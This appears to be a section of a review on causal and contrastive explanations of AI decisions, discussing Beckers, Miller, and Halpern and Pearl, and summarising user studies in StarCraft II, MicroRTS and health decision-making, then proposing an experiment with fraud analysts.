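Suppose a loan applicant has an income of $50,000 and made a deposit of $25,000. Her savings are $40,000 and her total is $250,000. The bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, which is true only as long as she leaves her savings alone. She may conclude that she doesn't need the savings and spend $20,000 of them. Her total then falls to $150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.

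Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as a set of values together with a set of variables to protect from intervention. Protecting the savings is different from holding them fixed at $40,000, which would itself be an intervention because a raise could no longer increase them.

His counterfactual explanations give a pair of values and include the same kind of condition. For the rejected applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000, the explanation is that her income was $75,000 rather than $85,000, given her initial deposit of $2,500 and provided that her savings still depend on her income in the same way. This is longer than "earn $10,000 more", but she is less likely to misuse it.

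Beckers also covers cases with more than one sufficient reason. Another applicant has an income of $250,000 and made a deposit of $50,000. Either alone would have got her the loan, so no change to her income alone would have led to a rejection. But if she spent all her savings, an income of $250,000 would still be enough, while $200,000 would not. Beckers therefore counts her having an income of $250,000 rather than $200,000 as an actual cause of the approval. This is useful to her if she is considering taking a lower-paid job and spending her savings.

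These distinctions matter only if some inputs cause others. Beckers proves that if none do, his different kinds of sufficient explanation coincide, as do his different kinds of counterfactual explanation. With DiConStruct's trivial graph, the explainer could therefore leave out the condition about what to protect. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, so his definitions don't cover what to show when an arrow is uncertain.

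### Contrasts and short answers

These definitions specify what an explanation must logically contain. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people expect from one. According to the survey, people ask why one thing happened instead of another (the foil). They rarely want the complete cause, and usually pick one or two causes from a very large number. They also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which is a reason to put "the device was suspicious" before "the device added 0.3 to the score".

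Which concepts to show can depend on the foil, the alternative outcome the person asks about. Suppose a fraud system can approve a payment, ask the customer to confirm it, or block it. It asks for confirmation if only the email is suspicious, and blocks the payment if the device is suspicious. When both are suspicious, the answer to "Why did the system block it instead of asking for confirmation?" is the device alone. The answer to "Why did the system block it instead of approving it?" must also include the email, because with an ordinary device the system would still have asked for confirmation.

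*Contrastive Explanation* (2018), also by Miller, builds this idea into Halpern and Pearl's definition. A contrastive cause pairs a cause of what happened with a corresponding event that would cause the foil. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates Miller's two versions of the definition, one for cases where the foil did not happen and one for cases where it did, as when a reviewer asks why the system blocked this payment but approved a similar one yesterday.

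Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select for an explanation, so there is reason to be cautious about copying how they select. Bjøru and colleagues point out that people may find an explanation more understandable if it confirms what they expected, so choosing explanations by how understandable they seem can introduce bias. If a hiring model responds to both experience and race, an explainer that shows only the expected cause, experience, will hide the effect of race, which most needs attention.

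Halpern and Pearl provide a way to measure what a shorter explanation loses:

goodness = P(X = x really is a cause of the outcome | X = x is true)

In one example, Victoria has a tan and went to the Canary Islands. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, "she went to the Canary Islands" is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. In the other 10% of cases, the tan came from a tanning salon. The complete explanation adds that it was sunny, but the partial one may be good enough for a hurried reviewer.

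An explanation can also be judged by how much less surprising it makes the event, which Halpern and Pearl call its explanatory power. The presence of oxygen can be a very good partial explanation of a forest fire by the goodness measure, but learning about it hardly makes the fire less surprising. Halpern and Pearl admit that they have no rule for trading off goodness, explanatory power and the probability that the explanation is true.

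### Do causal explanations improve understanding?

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations drawn from an SCM on 120 people recruited online. Participants watched a trained program play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The SCM connected nine variables, such as the number of workers and the number of enemy units destroyed. The researchers drew the graph themselves, and the program learned the equations from play.

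The explanations used only part of the SCM. To explain an action, the program followed the arrows from the action's first result to the final goals and left out most of the steps in between. For example, its explanation for building supply depots instead of barracks was that it had too few depots and needed more to destroy enemy units and buildings.

After asking "why" and "why not" questions about five video clips, the participants watched eight new clips and predicted the program's next action. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction. Each group had 30 people.

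| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| Causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant variables, without causal chains | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the groups without causal explanations had learned little. The simpler causal explanation did significantly better than the list of variables (p = 0.034) and no explanation (p = 0.006). The detailed version did not do significantly better than either, but the difference between the two causal versions could easily have been due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence for giving causal explanations than for keeping them short.

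*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) came closer to the local concept models that Moreira and colleagues propose. Its method explains a program that plays MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. Experts chose the concepts, which are quantities such as the number of friendly barracks or enemy heavy units. For each moment in the game, the method draws a graph with a weight on every arrow.

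Eight experienced players predicted what would happen next in the game. All eight answers were correct with the local graph, compared with four of eight with SHAP values and the ability to look back at earlier moments. The sample is tiny, and Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory. If each player answered one question in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. By chance alone, all four differences would favor the same condition one time in eight.

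The players in this study first learned the basics of causality and passed a quiz, but one was still confused by two unit types with negative arrows to each other until the researcher clarified that the arrows represented a trade-off in production. This is some evidence that people need more guidance than Bjøru and colleagues expect. They think causal explanations need no instructions because people already explain things causally. DiConStruct's graphs have no such loops, but they have negative arrows from absent concepts, which may be just as hard to read.

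### Trust is a separate question

Madumal and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the program and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. None of these ratings differed statistically significantly between the groups. People rated the simpler causal explanation as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the list of variables, so greater satisfaction with an explanation did not reliably lead to greater trust in the program.

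In the MicroRTS study, the average trust ratings for the local graphs were all above 4 out of 5. The players didn't rate the SHAP explanations in the same way, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from the causal relations. One player did say that the directed links gave them more confidence than SHAP did.

Higher trust isn't necessarily a good result. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their program may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft II player, and a clear explanation of a bad player should make people trust it less. A fraud reviewer needs to trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong, but neither study measured whether its participants did.

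### When causal diagrams make decisions worse

Predicting what a program will do is also different from making a good decision. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight. The options were a walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, and less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause.

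| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| Text about the causes of weight gain | 82.7% |
| Diagram of the same causes | 80.1% |

Both kinds of information made the answers worse. This experiment used a single question, and someone who chose the walk after reading that exercise affects weight had not misunderstood the diagram. But in a further experiment on managing diabetes, causal information helped people with no experience of the disease and led experienced people to make worse decisions. It also lowered the experienced people's confidence and raised the confidence of the others. Zheng and colleagues found that people could use causal models, and suspected that the problem came from familiarity with the subject, regardless of how much people knew about it.

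In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether the diagrams had contained too much information. In their first experiment, 263 people answered questions about managing weight with a complex diagram, a simple one for each question, or none. Four more experiments varied the subjects and the diagrams. Simple diagrams led to the best decisions. Highlighting the relevant path in a complex diagram also helped, but adding even a little irrelevant information to a simple one made decisions worse. When participants could choose how much to see, those who wanted the most complex information did worse, as did those who thought they needed none.

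These results fit Halpern and Pearl's requirement to leave out anything superfluous, and they suggest that letting users choose the level of detail won't solve the problem. The highlighting result is useful because an explainer could use highlighting and still keep the full graph on screen for anyone who wants to check it.

However, the simple diagrams in the first experiment contained only the causal paths that led to the answer the researchers considered correct, so they pointed towards that answer as well as removing clutter. A fraud explainer can't select paths this way, because the correct answer isn't available to it. If it shows only the concepts that raised the score, it will steer the reviewer towards the model's decision even when the model is wrong. A short explanation for a reviewer should therefore include the strongest concept that lowered the score, such as a good customer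 history.

It was still unclear in 2025 why causal information harms familiar decisions. To find out why, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues compared the accuracy of participants' decisions about health and money with the participants' written descriptions of how they had decided (*Causal information changes how we reason*, 2025).

### The test that is missing

None of these experiments tested a local SCM that links concepts to one another and to a black-box model's score. Moreira and colleagues evaluated DiConStruct for fidelity, concept accuracy and attribution diversity, not for its effect on users. The game studies gave people causal relations but asked them to predict events in a game. In Bogani and colleagues' bird study, people used concepts to make decisions, but the concepts had no causal relations.

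The findings on familiar decisions are a particular concern for fraud analysts and doctors, who know their subjects well. These findings may not carry over to explanations of a model, because the diagrams people saw described the world, about which they already had beliefs, while an analyst may have no idea how a model combines its concepts. But DiConStruct's arrows between concepts do describe patterns in the world, and these may conflict with what an experienced analyst believes about fraud.

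An experiment could settle much of this by showing analysts the same payments with the score alone, with concept attributions, with a short contrastive explanation, or with the full graph. It should count correct decisions separately for payments the model scored correctly and payments it scored incorrectly. Otherwise, an explanation that only makes analysts agree with an accurate model would look as good as one that helps them find its mistakes.
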